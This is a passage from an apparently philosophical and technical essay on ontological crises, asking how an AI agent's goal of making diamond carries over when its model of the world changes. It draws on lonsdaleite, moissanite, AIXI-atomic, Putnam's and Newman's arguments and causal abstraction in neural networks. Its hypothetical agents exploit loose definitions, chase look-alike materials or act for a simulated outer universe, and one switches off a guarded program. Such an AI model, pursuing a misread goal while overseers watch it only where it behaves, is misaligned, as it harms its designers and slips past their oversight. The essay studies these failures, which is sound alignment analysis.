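Each atom in lonsdaleite has three bonds within its layer and one to the next layer. Recent measurements conflict on whether the bond between layers is longer or shorter than the others. Zhu (2026), in *Vibrational spectroscopy identifies the bond asymmetry of hexagonal diamond*, calculated that it is longer by 0.024 ångströms, about 1.6%, and found that the published spectra match this result. Yudkowsky's definition specifies the number of bonds but not their lengths, so every atom in lonsdaleite qualifies as diamond either way.

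A stricter rule about an atom's immediate neighbours might not help. AFLOW, a database of crystal structures, describes an ideal form of lonsdaleite in which those neighbours have exactly the same arrangement as in diamond. The two crystals differ further out, where diamond has 24 atoms three bonds from any given atom and lonsdaleite has 25. Sunada describes the same difference in terms of rings. The smallest rings in both crystals have six atoms, but diamond's all have a zigzag shape that chemists call a "chair", while some of lonsdaleite's have a "boat" shape, with two opposite corners bent the same way.

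When Posnjak and colleagues built a diamond lattice from DNA, specifying four neighbours in a tetrahedron was not enough. Pieces with four equal arms at tetrahedral angles can form either diamond or its look-alike, and neither has an energy advantage, so without further guidance they tend to form a mixture. The team had to arrange the sticky DNA sequences at the end of each arm so that neighbouring pieces would bind most strongly when turned 60° relative to each other.

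Counting lonsdaleite as diamond is probably not a mistake for someone who wants a hard crystal of pure carbon, but it would be for someone who wants the ordinary lattice. The definition includes lonsdaleite either way, although whoever wrote it may never have considered the question. More such cases may turn up. *Original Ultra-hard Orthorhombic Carbon allotropes C8 with lonsdaleite-type lon topology* (2025) uses calculations to describe three other possible forms of carbon with bond lengths and angles close to lonsdaleite's.

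The definition also has a more ordinary loophole, because it applies to individual atoms and doesn't mention crystals. In butyl rubber, which is used for inner tubes, roughly a quarter of the carbon atoms are bound to four other carbon atoms, so they count as diamond under the definition.

### Choosing the closest match

A nearest-match mapping scores candidate categories on a list of features and picks the best, even if it doesn't meet every part of the old concept's definition. Suppose an agent learned the concept "diamond" in a jeweller's shop, where every diamond was clear and colourless. It then adopts an ontology that classifies materials by structure, and looks for the new category closest to its old concept.

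Three of the candidates are black diamond, cubic zirconia and moissanite. Black diamond is real diamond, usually opaque because it contains many dark inclusions. Cubic zirconia is a common imitation made of zirconium oxide. Moissanite is silicon carbide. Nassau, McClure and colleagues (1997) examined it in *Synthetic Moissanite*, when the company C3 was about to sell near-colourless stones as a new diamond substitute. The table treats near-colourless as colourless. Jewellers use a thermal probe to recognise diamond by how it conducts heat.

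| Feature of the old concept | Black diamond | Cubic zirconia | Moissanite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourless | no | yes | yes |
| Transparent | no | yes | yes |
| Scratches sapphire | yes | no | yes |
| Thermal probe reads "diamond" | yes | no | yes |
| Carbon bound to four carbons | yes | no | no |

The agent gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features that a candidate lacks. The lowest total wins.

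| Weights | Black diamond | Cubic zirconia | Moissanite | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every feature | 2 | 3 | 1 | moissanite |
| 3 for colour and transparency, 1 for the rest | 6 | 3 | 1 | moissanite |
| 3 for the carbon bonds, 1 for the rest | 2 | 5 | 3 | black diamond |

If all features have equal weight, moissanite scores higher than black diamond, which is real diamond. If appearance has more weight, cubic zirconia does too. When every other feature has a weight of 1, black diamond scores highest only if the carbon bonds have a weight above 2.

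The agent can't learn the right weights from its experience in the shop, because every diamond it saw there had all five features and it never saw one feature without the others. If the only other stones were glass, almost any weights would have sorted the stock perfectly. The weights start to matter when the agent needs the mapping, which is when it meets something that has only some of the features.

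Measuring the features more precisely would not remove the problem. Nassau and colleagues list the dispersion, which gives a gem its flashes of colour, as 0.044 for diamond, about 0.06 for cubic zirconia and 0.104 for moissanite, so cubic zirconia is closer to diamond in dispersion. But moissanite is closer in density. Diamond is 3.52 times as dense as water, moissanite 3.22 times, and cubic zirconia between 5.56 and 6 times. Somebody still has to decide how large a difference in density is as bad as a given difference in dispersion.

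Jewellers had a similar problem with a single feature. Thermal probes could tell diamond from the older imitations, but they identified moissanite as diamond because its thermal properties are so close. Moissanite was a new material that the probes' designers had not had to consider. A person can still recognise it because it splits light in two, which makes the edges of the back facets look double. C3 also developed an electronic tester, which signals when it touches anything other than moissanite. C3's instructions are therefore to use a thermal probe first, because the tester gives the same signal for glass as for diamond.

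### Why maximising makes the error worse

An agent that only sorts existing stones may make few mistakes even with a faulty description of diamond. For example, the description that doesn't specify six protons per atom also fits crystals of pure silicon. But natural silicon is nearly always combined with oxygen, and pure silicon crystals are very rare outside factories. The faulty description and the correct one would therefore agree on almost every natural crystal.

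But an agent told to make as much diamond as possible will look for whatever counts as diamond and takes the fewest resources to make. Suppose it has B units of resources, and each atom takes c units to turn into diamond or s units to turn into crystalline silicon. It can make B/c atoms of diamond, B/s atoms of silicon, or a mixture with a total in between. If s is even slightly lower than c, the best plan is to make only silicon. An error that affected one crystal in a million while the agent was sorting now affects every crystal it makes.

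Silicon is also much easier to find at the Earth's surface. KnowledgeDoor's *Element Abundances in the Earth's Crust* gives 282,000 parts per million for silicon and 200 for carbon, by mass. A silicon atom is about 2.3 times as heavy as a carbon atom, so there are roughly 600 silicon atoms for each carbon atom. Both elements also take effort to process, because the agent has to strip oxygen from the silicon, while making diamond from carbon requires high pressure or slow growth from a gas. But once the agent ran short of easily collected carbon, silicon would very likely take less effort overall.

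In the solar system as a whole, however, carbon atoms outnumber silicon atoms by about ten to one, based on the figures Nave reproduces in *Abundances of the Elements in the Earth's Crust*. The same agent might therefore fill the Earth with silicon and make real diamond elsewhere. Designers who watched it only where it made diamond would get no warning of what it would do on Earth.

The way an agent measures quantity can also change which look-alike it prefers. The DNA lattice has eight pieces in each cube of 170 nanometres, and each piece contains about 8,000 pairs of DNA letters, so its density is roughly 0.014 grams per cubic centimetre, compared with 3.5 for diamond. If the agent counts units, the DNA lattice is a very poor choice, because one piece weighs as much as hundreds of thousands of carbon atoms. If it measures the volume that the pattern fills, the lattice is a better choice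 than diamond, because it fills the same volume with about 1/250 of the mass.

Some errors shrink when an agent maximises. Butyl rubber may be easier to make than diamond at first, but only about one in four of its carbon atoms counts, compared with nearly every atom in a diamond. Once carbon is the limiting resource, an agent that wants the highest total has to turn the rubber into diamond. It would also have little reason to make lonsdaleite, which counts no more than ordinary diamond under the definition. Lonsdaleite also takes more energy to form, according to NSFC's *Hexagonal Diamond Has Been Developed by Chinese Researchers* (2026), a statement from the Chinese foundation that funded the Zhengzhou team.

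An unnecessary requirement in the agent's description of diamond may do little harm. For example, an agent that recognised diamonds only when they were shaped like cut gems would make huge numbers of uniform stones, but they would still be diamond. A description that is too narrow therefore seems safer than one that is too broad, unless it is so narrow that nothing in the real world meets it.

### AIXI-atomic

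Yudkowsky's example is AIXI-atomic, a theoretical variant of AIXI, the agent with unlimited computing power that Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every program that could be turning its actions into its sensory inputs. It favours simpler programs and discounts those that predict badly. As de Blanc notes, AIXI avoids ontological crises by maximising only the values in its reward channel. But it can't aim at diamond, because it has no general way to find diamonds inside the programs it considers.

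AIXI-atomic solves that problem by allowing only one kind of program, a simulation of a universe made of classical atoms, as a physicist in 1900 might have described it. Each simulated atom has a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bound to it. The utility function counts the carbon atoms bound to exactly four other carbon atoms. This function works on every hypothesis the agent can consider, so apparently nothing needs to be translated.

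But the real universe is not made of classical atoms. To give the agent a fair start, Yudkowsky assumes that its simulations reproduce everything its programmers had observed when they built it. The agent then sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. It can't adopt quantum physics because none of its hypotheses has that form. He expects it to settle on the simplest classical universe that would produce the same observations, which likely contains an enormous computer made of classical atoms. This computer simulates a quantum universe and controls what the agent's webcam shows.

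On this hypothesis, the diamonds in front of the webcam are only data in the computer's memory, so they contain no type-6 atoms for the utility function to count. The imagined outer universe where the computer stands does contain such atoms, so the agent will try to increase the amount of diamond there. Arbital leaves open what the agent would actually do, which is hard to guess, but the agent would have no reason of its own to make diamond here.

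Letting the agent believe in quantum physics is not enough to fix this if its utility function can't find carbon in quantum models. Suppose the function returns the same number k for all of them, and the agent gives a probability p to the classical universe with the computer. The expected utility of an action a is then

EU(a) = (1 − p)k + p · E[diamond in the outer universe | a].

The first term is the same for every action, so only the second affects the agent's choice. Even if p is one in a billion, and the agent is almost certain that quantum physics is correct, it will still act entirely for the sake of the outer universe.

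This case differs from silicon and moissanite because diamond in the outer universe would fully meet the definition. The agent has kept its description of diamond, but the description no longer refers to the diamond that people can dig up and hold.

Nobody would build AIXI-atomic, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast. Paul Christiano objected in the comments that the difficulty comes from the choice of example. Yudkowsky also considered identifying diamonds as the causes of labelled pictures. He expected a realistic agent to use a map with several levels, with wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. If "diamond" had its own entry at a higher level, that entry might survive a change in the physics below it. But Arbital describes no formal method for this. The agent may also face the problem well before it discovers new physics, for example when it finds a more efficient way to store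 what it already knows.

### When the definition doesn't cover the case

Suppose the agent does make the sensible move to nuclear physics and takes a carbon atom to be a nucleus with six protons and its electrons. It then finds that carbon atoms can have different numbers of neutrons. The original definition doesn't mention these variants, called isotopes, because classical atoms have no neutrons.

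Arbital's example is carbon-14, which has eight neutrons. Yudkowsky compares asking whether it counts as carbon to asking whether a chimpanzee counts as a person. Carbon-13 would be a more practical example, because any agent that makes diamond from natural carbon will have to deal with it immediately. According to *Carbon*, a page by the international commission on atomic weights (CIAAW), about 99% of carbon atoms are carbon-12 and about 1% are carbon-13, while carbon-14 occurs only in traces.

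The structural description requires six things Z, meaning six neutrons, so only carbon-12 qualifies, though probably by accident. It also requires four neighbours of the same kind. In natural diamond, the chance that an atom and its four neighbours are all carbon-12 is about 0.99⁵, or 95%, so the description, read literally, excludes about one atom in twenty. A maximiser that used it would separate the isotopes first and leave the carbon-13 out.

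If the programmer removes the clause about Z, every isotope qualifies, including carbon-14. That is a problem because carbon-14 is radioactive and decays into nitrogen, with half the atoms gone after 5,730 years, so a diamond made of it would not stay diamond. Carbon-13 is stable, and whether it matters depends on why someone wanted diamond. A jeweller would not see any difference, but an engineer who uses diamond to cool electronics might well care, because nearly pure carbon-12 diamond conducts heat better than natural diamond. The old utility function contains no preference between carbon-12 and carbon-13, so the programmer could include or exclude carbon-13 without getting the translation wrong.

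## Can structure alone settle what a value refers to?

Yudkowsky's program for finding diamond doesn't use the word "carbon", but it still uses words for relations, so it has to recognise when one thing binds another and when two things are near each other. A sufficiently new physics might replace those relations too, and the program would then have to look for any relation with the same pattern as binding. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the Cambridge mathematician Max Newman showed that such a search has little information to guide it. He was answering Bertrand Russell, who held that people know the qualities of their own perceptions but only the structure of everything else.

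### Three pebbles and a spoon

Newman used "the same structure" to mean that two systems are isomorphic. In his example, a drawing represents a group of people with a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who know each other. The drawing has the same structure as the group, although dots are nothing like people.

Suppose there are three pebbles, A, B and C. A is older than B, and B is older than C, so "older than" holds for the pairs (A, B), (B, C) and (A, C). Someone who knew only the structure could say that there are three things and that some relation puts them in order.

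We can define a relation S on a spoon, a cup and a lamp that holds for the pairs (spoon, cup), (cup, lamp) and (spoon, lamp), and no others. S puts the three objects in order from first to last, so the report about the pebbles is also true of them. The same method works for any structure, provided there are exactly as many things as the structure has elements. We pair the things one to one with the elements, and define the new relation to hold between two things exactly when the original relation holds between their partners. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains that the number of things is therefore all that is left to learn by observation.

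The trick also works on the pebbles themselves. Three pebbles can be ordered in six ways, and each pebble comes first in two of them. Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if it holds the oldest pebble and 0 otherwise. If a translation replaces "older than" with "some relation that has this structure", the agent can get a utility of 1 by picking up any pebble, because each one comes first under some such relation.

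The same problem arises for diamond. Suppose 18 million grains of sand are divided into a million groups of 18, one grain for each proton, neutron and electron in a carbon-12 atom, and the groups are paired using a list of which atoms bind to which in a real diamond. If any list of pairs can count as binding, the sand is a diamond of a million atoms. The agent could then make more diamond only by increasing the number of things, for example by crushing the sand into more grains.

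S could be dismissed as just a list, not a real relation, but real relations that give the same order are easy to find. Newman considered this objection, and called a relation "fictitious" if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between. If we chalk the numbers 1, 2 and 3 on the spoon, the cup and the lamp, "has a lower number than" gives the same order as S without being a mere list. In Newman's own example, four events are named with one Roman and three Greek letters, and the relation is "denoted by letters of different alphabets".

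That relation is trivial, and Russell might have said that physics is about important ones. Newman answered that nobody can compare the importance of relations while knowing only which things they connect. The alternative was to make importance a basic quality of the world, which he thought absurd. He concluded that Russell had to allow direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as two events being next to each other in a causal process. Russell replied by letter that April, and readers have usually taken the letter as a concession. *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (Landini, 2018) argues that a "not" is missing from the letter, which would change our understanding of how Russell saw the challenge.

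De Blanc's search mostly escapes this objection. Newman allowed that statements about structure are informative when they concern a definite relation given in advance, and the search has such relations on both sides. It can pair the corridor's cells in any way, but it can't change what "a step right leads from this cell to that one" means. The objection gets stronger as a search has more freedom to choose the relations. A program that may treat any pattern among the numbers in a learned model as "binding" has a great deal of that freedom, so it may find a match for diamond only because the model is large.

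### Changing every referent while every sentence keeps its truth value

The philosopher Hilary Putnam turned the same construction against a common view of truth. Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, imagined an ideal theory that is consistent and passes every test anyone could make. Because it is consistent, there is some collection of objects and relations, called a model, of which it is true, and logic guarantees one of the same size as the world. Pair the model's objects one to one with pieces of the world and carry the relations across, as with the spoon. The theory is now true of the world. Putnam asked what it could then mean for such a theory to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* presents this as a dilemma: either a theory that passes every conceivable test could still be false, or words like "cat" are massively indeterminate,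 and Putnam found both absurd. (He later used a similar construction to argue that a rock carries out every computation of a certain kind.)

In his 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam instead started from a correct interpretation and shuffled which objects its words refer to. *Putnam's model theoretic argument* (Iseda, 1997) illustrates the idea with three words and five objects. Here is a version with four objects, in which a diamond is in a safe and a piece of glass is in a drawer.

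| Expression | Ordinary reading | Shuffled reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Gem" | the diamond | the glass |
| "Paste" | the glass | the safe |
| "Safe" | the safe | the drawer |
| "Drawer" | the drawer | the diamond |
| "is a diamond" | true of the diamond | true of the glass |
| "is in" | diamond and safe; glass and drawer | glass and drawer; safe and diamond |

"Gem is in Safe" is true on the ordinary reading. On the shuffled reading it is about the glass and the drawer, which are a listed pair, so it is still true. "Paste is in Safe" is false on the ordinary reading. On the shuffled reading it is about the safe and the drawer, which are not a listed pair, so it is still false. The shuffle changes what all four names refer to without changing the truth value of any sentence.

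To see why, let p be the shuffle, which takes the diamond to the glass, the glass to the safe, the safe to the drawer and the drawer to the diamond. A name that referred to x now refers to p(x), and a predicate now applies to p(x) exactly when it used to apply to x. The two changes cancel, so a simple sentence keeps its truth value. Longer sentences are built from simple ones with words like "not", "and" and "something", so they keep their truth values too. Unlike the equally good translations in the sealed box, this argument doesn't need a symmetry in the model, because the predicates change along with the names.

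Suppose an agent has a utility of 1 when "Gem is in Safe" is true and 0 when it is false. Whether an agent with the shuffled reading would guard the glass depends on how that reading continues into states that have not happened yet.

Putnam's 1981 version covers every possible state. "Is in" relates p(x) to p(y) whenever x really is inside y. If a thief moves the diamond to the drawer, "Gem is in Safe" becomes false on both readings. Every state keeps the same utility, so the agent guards the diamond as before, and the owner has no reason to worry even if philosophers can still debate what the agent's words refer to.

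Suppose instead that "is in" refers permanently to the two listed pairs. This reading also fits every fact about the present. But nothing the thief does can then make "Gem is in Safe" false, so the agent's utility stays at 1 while the thief walks out with the diamond. A theory that only describes how things are can't exclude this reading. This is a problem for a utility function, which also has to rank states that the agent could bring about or prevent.

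A third possible mapping takes the names from the shuffled column and "is in" from the ordinary one. The goal is then to have the glass in the drawer, where it already is, and the agent no longer cares about the diamond. This mistake is easier to catch because it makes other beliefs false. For example, "Paste is in Drawer" would then mean that the safe is inside the diamond. So shuffling the whole language is less dangerous to a utility function than shuffling part of it, and checking many sentences together can detect some partial shuffles.

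W. V. Quine had reached a similar conclusion before Putnam, that nothing in how people use their words settles which objects the words refer to. He called this the inscrutability of reference and developed it in his Columbia lectures, "Ontological Relativity". According to Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, Quine's favourite argument for it relied on proxy functions, which replace each object with another and reinterpret the predicates to match, as p does. For example, a proxy function could replace every body with the region of space it fills.

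Quine's best-known example was a foreign word that people use when a rabbit goes by. It might refer to rabbits, undetached parts of rabbits, or brief stages of a rabbit's life. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it and at a stage of its life. Asking whether this is the same one as before doesn't settle the question either, because a translator can reinterpret "same" so that the answers fit any of the three.

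A program that translates nouns one at a time may leave out that second adjustment. Suppose an agent wants there to be as many rabbits as possible over the next ten years, and the program maps "rabbit" to one-year stages of rabbits without changing how the agent counts. The agent would then value one rabbit that lives for eight years as much as eight rabbits that live for one year each, although the eight were clearly better under the old goal.

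### Why causes might be "just more theory"

In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) began his defence with a case where fixing reference by description works well. A detective introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. If nobody fits the description perfectly, the name can refer to whoever comes closest, and if two people fit equally well, it refers indeterminately to both. This resembles a nearest-match mapping, and it works because the rest of the detective's vocabulary already has referents. Putnam's conclusion follows only if every word gets its referent this way at once. In that case, almost any world with enough things in it can make almost any consistent theory true. Lewis credited Newman with anticipating the argument.

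For an agent that changes its ontology, this suggests keeping as many terms as possible attached to their referents and translating the rest by their relations to those terms. But something has to attach the first terms, and many philosophers have proposed that causes do this. On a causal theory, "Gem" refers to the diamond because the diamond was in front of the camera when the agent learned the name, and the glass played no part in the agent's learning it.

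Putnam replied that it is just as puzzling how the word "causes" gets its referent. We can add the agent's record of the name to the four objects above, along with the sentence "Gem caused the record". That sentence stays true if we extend the shuffle so that "caused" holds between the glass and whatever "the record" now refers to. The causal theory of reference was meant to determine which interpretation is correct, but it is "just more theory", another set of sentences to interpret.

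Lewis answered that this misunderstands the constraint, which requires the correct interpretation to assign "Gem" to the thing that actually caused its use, not to make a causal theory true. He admitted that a sceptic can keep asking what the words of this answer refer to, and that nobody can win an argument in which that question is always allowed, but the answer may still be correct.

He seems right about people, whose words can have referents without anyone stating how. But a programmer has to build the constraint into a machine, so the distinction matters in practice. If the program searches the agent's world-model for something that behaves like a cause, then "cause" is another term to match, and Putnam's retort applies. If the programmer connects the name to a working camera, the light and the wiring produce the picture whatever anyone takes "cause" to mean. This connection excludes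 the glass, but not the front surface of the diamond or the light coming off it, which also helped to cause the picture.

van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, took a third way out. I can't sensibly doubt that "cat", in the language I am now speaking, refers to cats, so for a speaker there is no gap between word and thing to fill. That may well dissolve Putnam's puzzle for speakers. It is less help in an ontological crisis, where the utility function is in a vocabulary that the agent has stopped using to describe the world, and somebody has to say what its words refer to in the new one.

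### Naturalness as something a program could measure

Lewis, following a suggestion by G. H. Merrill, looked for a constraint in the referents rather than in causes. A few classes follow real similarities and differences in nature, but most are arbitrary. For example, Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, count negative charge as far more natural than a mixed property that a thing has if it carries negative charge or belongs to a spoon. Lewis proposed that natural things and classes are more eligible as referents. He openly accepted that this was close to the basic "importance" that Newman had called absurd.

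Lewis's proposal gives the right result in the four-object world. The ordinary "is in" is far more natural because it is a familiar spatial relation, while the shuffled one relates a piece of glass to the drawer around it but also a safe to the diamond inside it. Lewis treated eligibility as a matter of degree and weighed it against how much of what people believe comes out true. He didn't expect weighing the two to settle every case. The rabbit-parts and rabbit-stages in Quine's example seemed to him only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all.

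Lewis left open what naturalness ultimately is. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* describes several options, including a basic division among properties that nobody can analyse further, which a program couldn't calculate. But Lewis also gave a hint that is more useful to a programmer. He took the most natural properties to be those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and other properties to be more natural the shorter the chain of definitions connecting them to these. The chains for cats, pencils and puddles are long, but he thought those for arbitrary jumbles would be far longer.

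A search could use this by giving each candidate referent m a cost,

Cost(m) = errors(m) + λ · length(m),

where errors(m) counts the old judgements that m makes false, length(m) is the length of its definition in the new ontology, and λ sets how many errors a shorter definition is worth. This can rescue a concept from its owner's mistakes. If a child's sums contain a few errors, the best interpretation is still that "plus" means addition, and not some peculiar operation that matches every slip.

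The same pull toward short definitions can also move a value onto the wrong thing. Suppose an agent that collects gems counts diamond, ruby, amber and precious opal as gems, but not table salt or window glass. In the new ontology, "crystal" has a definition of 10 symbols, while the shortest definition that fits all six judgements has 100. "Crystal" gets three of the six wrong, because it excludes amber and opal and includes salt. Its penalty is 3 + 10λ, compared with 100λ for the exact definition. If λ is above 1/30, the search selects "crystal", and an agent that wants a large collection will collect large amounts of salt.

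Whether λ should be smaller depends on whether the valued thing is natural, which is what the search was supposed to find out. Diamond is a good case for Lewis, since its definition needs little more than six protons and four bonds. Gems, weeds and heirlooms are bad cases, because people sort them by taste, use or history. Even for diamond, naturalness can't exclude look-alikes that share most of the definition, though it is much better at excluding things like spoons. Silicon with 14 protons is about as natural as carbon with six, and lonsdaleite is also a natural kind of crystal.

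The lengths also depend on the vocabulary. Lewis mentions the colour "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined before then. Grue needs a longer definition than green if the basic words are "green" and "blue", but a shorter one if they are "grue" and its mirror image "bleen". Switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the lengths by at most the length of a program that translates between them, but this can easily exceed the 90 symbols at stake in the gem example.

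Lewis would say that physics discovers which vocabulary is right, but in an ontological crisis the agent's physics has just changed, and it may change again. *access to reference magnets bitter pill* (2017) attributes to Tim Button and Jared Warren a more general worry about how creatures like us could have come to recognise where nature's joints are, if it has any. A person's words might refer to natural things even if the person doesn't know which things are natural, but a program that ranks candidates by naturalness needs a procedure for determining how natural each one is.

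Brian Weatherson has suggested a different measure. As Drobňák explains it, a property is more natural if someone needs less evidence to form a belief about it. One could test this, for example by counting how many examples a learning program needs before it applies a concept correctly. But the result would depend on the program, and one that couldn't tell moissanite from diamond by sight would treat the two as a single, very natural kind. Recent work on "natural latents" also looks for a statistical definition.

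Lewis may not have held the theory usually attributed to him, that a predicate means the most natural property that roughly fits its use. Weatherson questions this reading in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*. *Lewis on magnetism* points out that the paradox Lewis wanted to dissolve was Putnam's claim that our total theory can't be false, not a puzzle about what single words refer to. Eligibility may dissolve that paradox and still be too weak to pick out one referent for each term in a utility function.

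### Newtonian mass

In the cases so far, one mapping was usually right and the difficulty was finding it. Hartry Field's *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) describes a case where there may be no single right mapping. Newton's physics has one quantity called mass, and special relativity has two that could be its successor. Proper mass, m₀, is the mass of a body as measured by someone moving with it. Relativistic mass grows with speed v and equals γm₀, where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) and c is the speed of light.

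The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Equivalence of Mass and Energy* sets out two Newtonian principles. Momentum is mass times velocity, and a body's mass, unlike its momentum, doesn't depend on the observer's motion. In relativity, momentum is γm₀v, so no quantity satisfies both principles. For example, a body with a proper mass (m₀) of 1 kg that passes an observer at 0.6 times the speed of light has a γ of 1.25.

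| | Proper mass | Relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| Value for this observer | 1 kg | 1.25 kg |
| Same for every observer? | yes | no |
| Momentum equals this mass times velocity? | no | yes |

Each candidate satisfies one of the old laws and violates the other. Newton's contemporaries had no reason to choose between them, because at 300 metres per second the two masses of a 1 kg body differ by half a billionth of a gram. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Field as concluding that the Newtonian word "mass" partially refers to both quantities and determinately refers to neither. Lewis resisted Putnam's wholesale indeterminacy, but he thought it undeniable that indeterminacy exists in cases like this, where the rival interpretations have much in common.

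Proper mass is arguably the better candidate, since it is the same for every observer and is what physicists today usually mean by "mass". But relativistic mass is just a body's energy divided by c², and energy is a fairly natural quantity too. In *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, Rivat proposes looking for referents that one can specify within the range where the old theory was accurate. This lets successful old terms refer even though their theories fail elsewhere, but it is hard to see how it could distinguish the two masses, which are practically equal throughout that range.

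The choice of mapping can change what an agent that values mass does. If it owns a 1 kg block of gold, accelerating the block to 0.6 times the speed of light gains it nothing if "mass" maps to rest mass, but a quarter more mass if it maps to relativistic mass. Field's treatment of truth suggests a cautious policy. He counted a Newtonian sentence as true if it is true on both readings and false if it is false on both. Similarly, the agent could prefer one state to another only when both mappings do. It would choose a 2 kg block at rest over a 1 kg block at rest. Offered 1.1 kg at rest or 1 kg at 0.6 times the speed of light, it would have no preference, because the mappings disagree, and could ask its owner.

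Even if the word "mass" never referred definitely to either proper mass or relativistic mass, the person whose values are being translated may have grounds to choose between them. Someone who sells gold by the kilogram wants proper mass, since a buyer will weigh the block at rest. Someone who wanted a heavy projectile because of its momentum has a reason to choose relativistic mass.

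## Does it help to require that causes and effects match as well?

A list of pairs can imitate any relation among things that don't change. Imitating causes and effects looks harder, because the match has to hold even after somebody changes something. In the example of the safe, the reading that treated "is in" as a fixed list failed as soon as a thief moved the diamond. We might therefore keep values from attaching to stand-ins by requiring each part of the new ontology to affect the others as its old counterpart did. Philosophers have debated this requirement for decades in trying to say what makes a physical object run a particular program, and AI researchers have recently tested it on neural networks.

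### A rock that runs a program

In the 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a finite set of states and a rule for which state comes next. Shagrir, a philosopher of computation, compares this with John Searle's 1992 claim that the wall behind him implemented WordStar, an early word processor.

Suppose a watchman program guards a diamond by alternating each minute between checking the lock (state A) and checking the alarm (state B). From 12:00 to 12:04 it goes through A, B, A, B. Putnam's method shows in four steps that a rock outside went through the same sequence of states.

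1. Divide the period into four intervals of one minute.
2. For each interval, collect all the complete physical states that the rock passed through. Call these collections s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄. They don't overlap, because outside radiation keeps changing the rock and it is never in exactly the same state twice.
3. Say that the rock is in state a whenever it is in s₁ or s₃, and in state b whenever it is in s₂ or s₄.
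4. Pair a with A and b with B.

The rock went through the states a, b, a, b, so under this mapping it ran the program. An agent that wanted the watchman to keep running could adopt the mapping and switch the computer off to save electricity.

An obvious objection is that "s₁ or s₃" is not a natural state. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, did not rely on this objection because he saw no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it. He looked instead at what the rock would have done in other circumstances.

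### What would have happened

If someone had warmed the rock slightly at 12:01, it might have entered a state outside s₂, and the sequence would have broken off. Chalmers requires the transitions to be reliable, so whenever the system is in a state paired with A, however it got there, it must move to a state paired with B.

The program also has instructions it never used that day. If it finds the lock open (state C), it sounds the alarm (state D). Putnam's mapping pairs nothing with C or D, so it matches the record of one run rather than the program.

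This requirement rules out the rock, but Chalmers showed that a slightly more complex object passes both tests. The object needs a clock, which steps through its states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. We can pair each combination of clock state and dial setting with a program state.

| | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
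| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | D | D |

If the dial had been at 2, the object would have gone from C to D and stayed there, which is what the program does once the alarm is sounding. Every transition holds, including those that never happened, even though the dial isn't connected to any lock. The same method works for every finite automaton without inputs.

Chalmers therefore required more structure. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes his solution, an automaton whose state is a list of values, one for each part. An object implements the automaton only if the object divides into corresponding parts that affect one another in the same way. A watchman would need one part for the lock and another for the alarm, and a change in the first would have to cause the change in the second. The clock and dial fail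 this test because each program state corresponds to a combination of both, and neither plays the role of the alarm.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replied with the weaker claim that, over a limited time, every open system implements the trace of a program's run. He was arguing against the theory that minds are computations, and whether states that never occur can matter there is an open question. The answer is clearer for an agent's goals, because a utility function also has to rank states that never occur.

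Versions of this test are still in use. Dehghani (2026), in *Autonomous Physical Computation*, requires that

Π(F(x)) = G(Π(x)),

where F is the physical change from one moment to the next, G is the program's rule, and Π gives each physical state x its label. This is what a structural mapping demands of two ontologies, with the program in place of the old one. The labels must also be stable under noise, which excludes Putnam's rock.

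### Swapping parts between two runs of a network

Neural networks are a good place to try such requirements, because researchers can set any internal value and watch what follows. Geiger and colleagues recommend a theory called causal abstraction as the precise form of the idea. It treats both the network and a simpler algorithm as causal models, which consist of variables and rules for computing each variable from others. An intervention overrides a rule and holds a variable at a chosen value. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if a translation τ satisfies

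τ(network's state after an intervention) = algorithm's state after the matching intervention

for every intervention in an agreed set.

Trained networks rarely keep one concept in one neuron. Researchers therefore use an alignment map φ, a reversible function that turns a layer's activity into an equally long list of new numbers. They then assign some of those numbers to each variable of the algorithm. The usual linear φ can only rotate or reflect the layer's activity, while a non-linear φ can also bend it.

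One standard task gives a network two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. One possible algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. To find out whether a network works this way, researchers run it on two inputs, a base and a source.

| | First pair | Second pair | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
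| Base | ruby, ruby (match) | pearl, opal (no match) | no |
| Source | ruby, pearl (no match) | opal, opal (match) | no |
| Base, with "first pair matches" copied from the source | no match | no match | yes |

Researchers take the numbers assigned to "first pair matches" from the source run, put them into the base run, apply the inverse of φ, and let the network finish. The swap succeeds if the network now outputs "yes". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. In the usual method, distributed alignment search, a program trains φ to raise this accuracy while keeping the network fixed, then measures the accuracy on swaps not used in training.

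### Any algorithm fits any network

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved, under five assumptions, that if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network, so this test rules out none of them.

- The possible inputs are countable, so that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
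- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activity.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activity that leads to it.
- The network is big enough to give every variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions like the swap above, which only insert values that some input could have produced.

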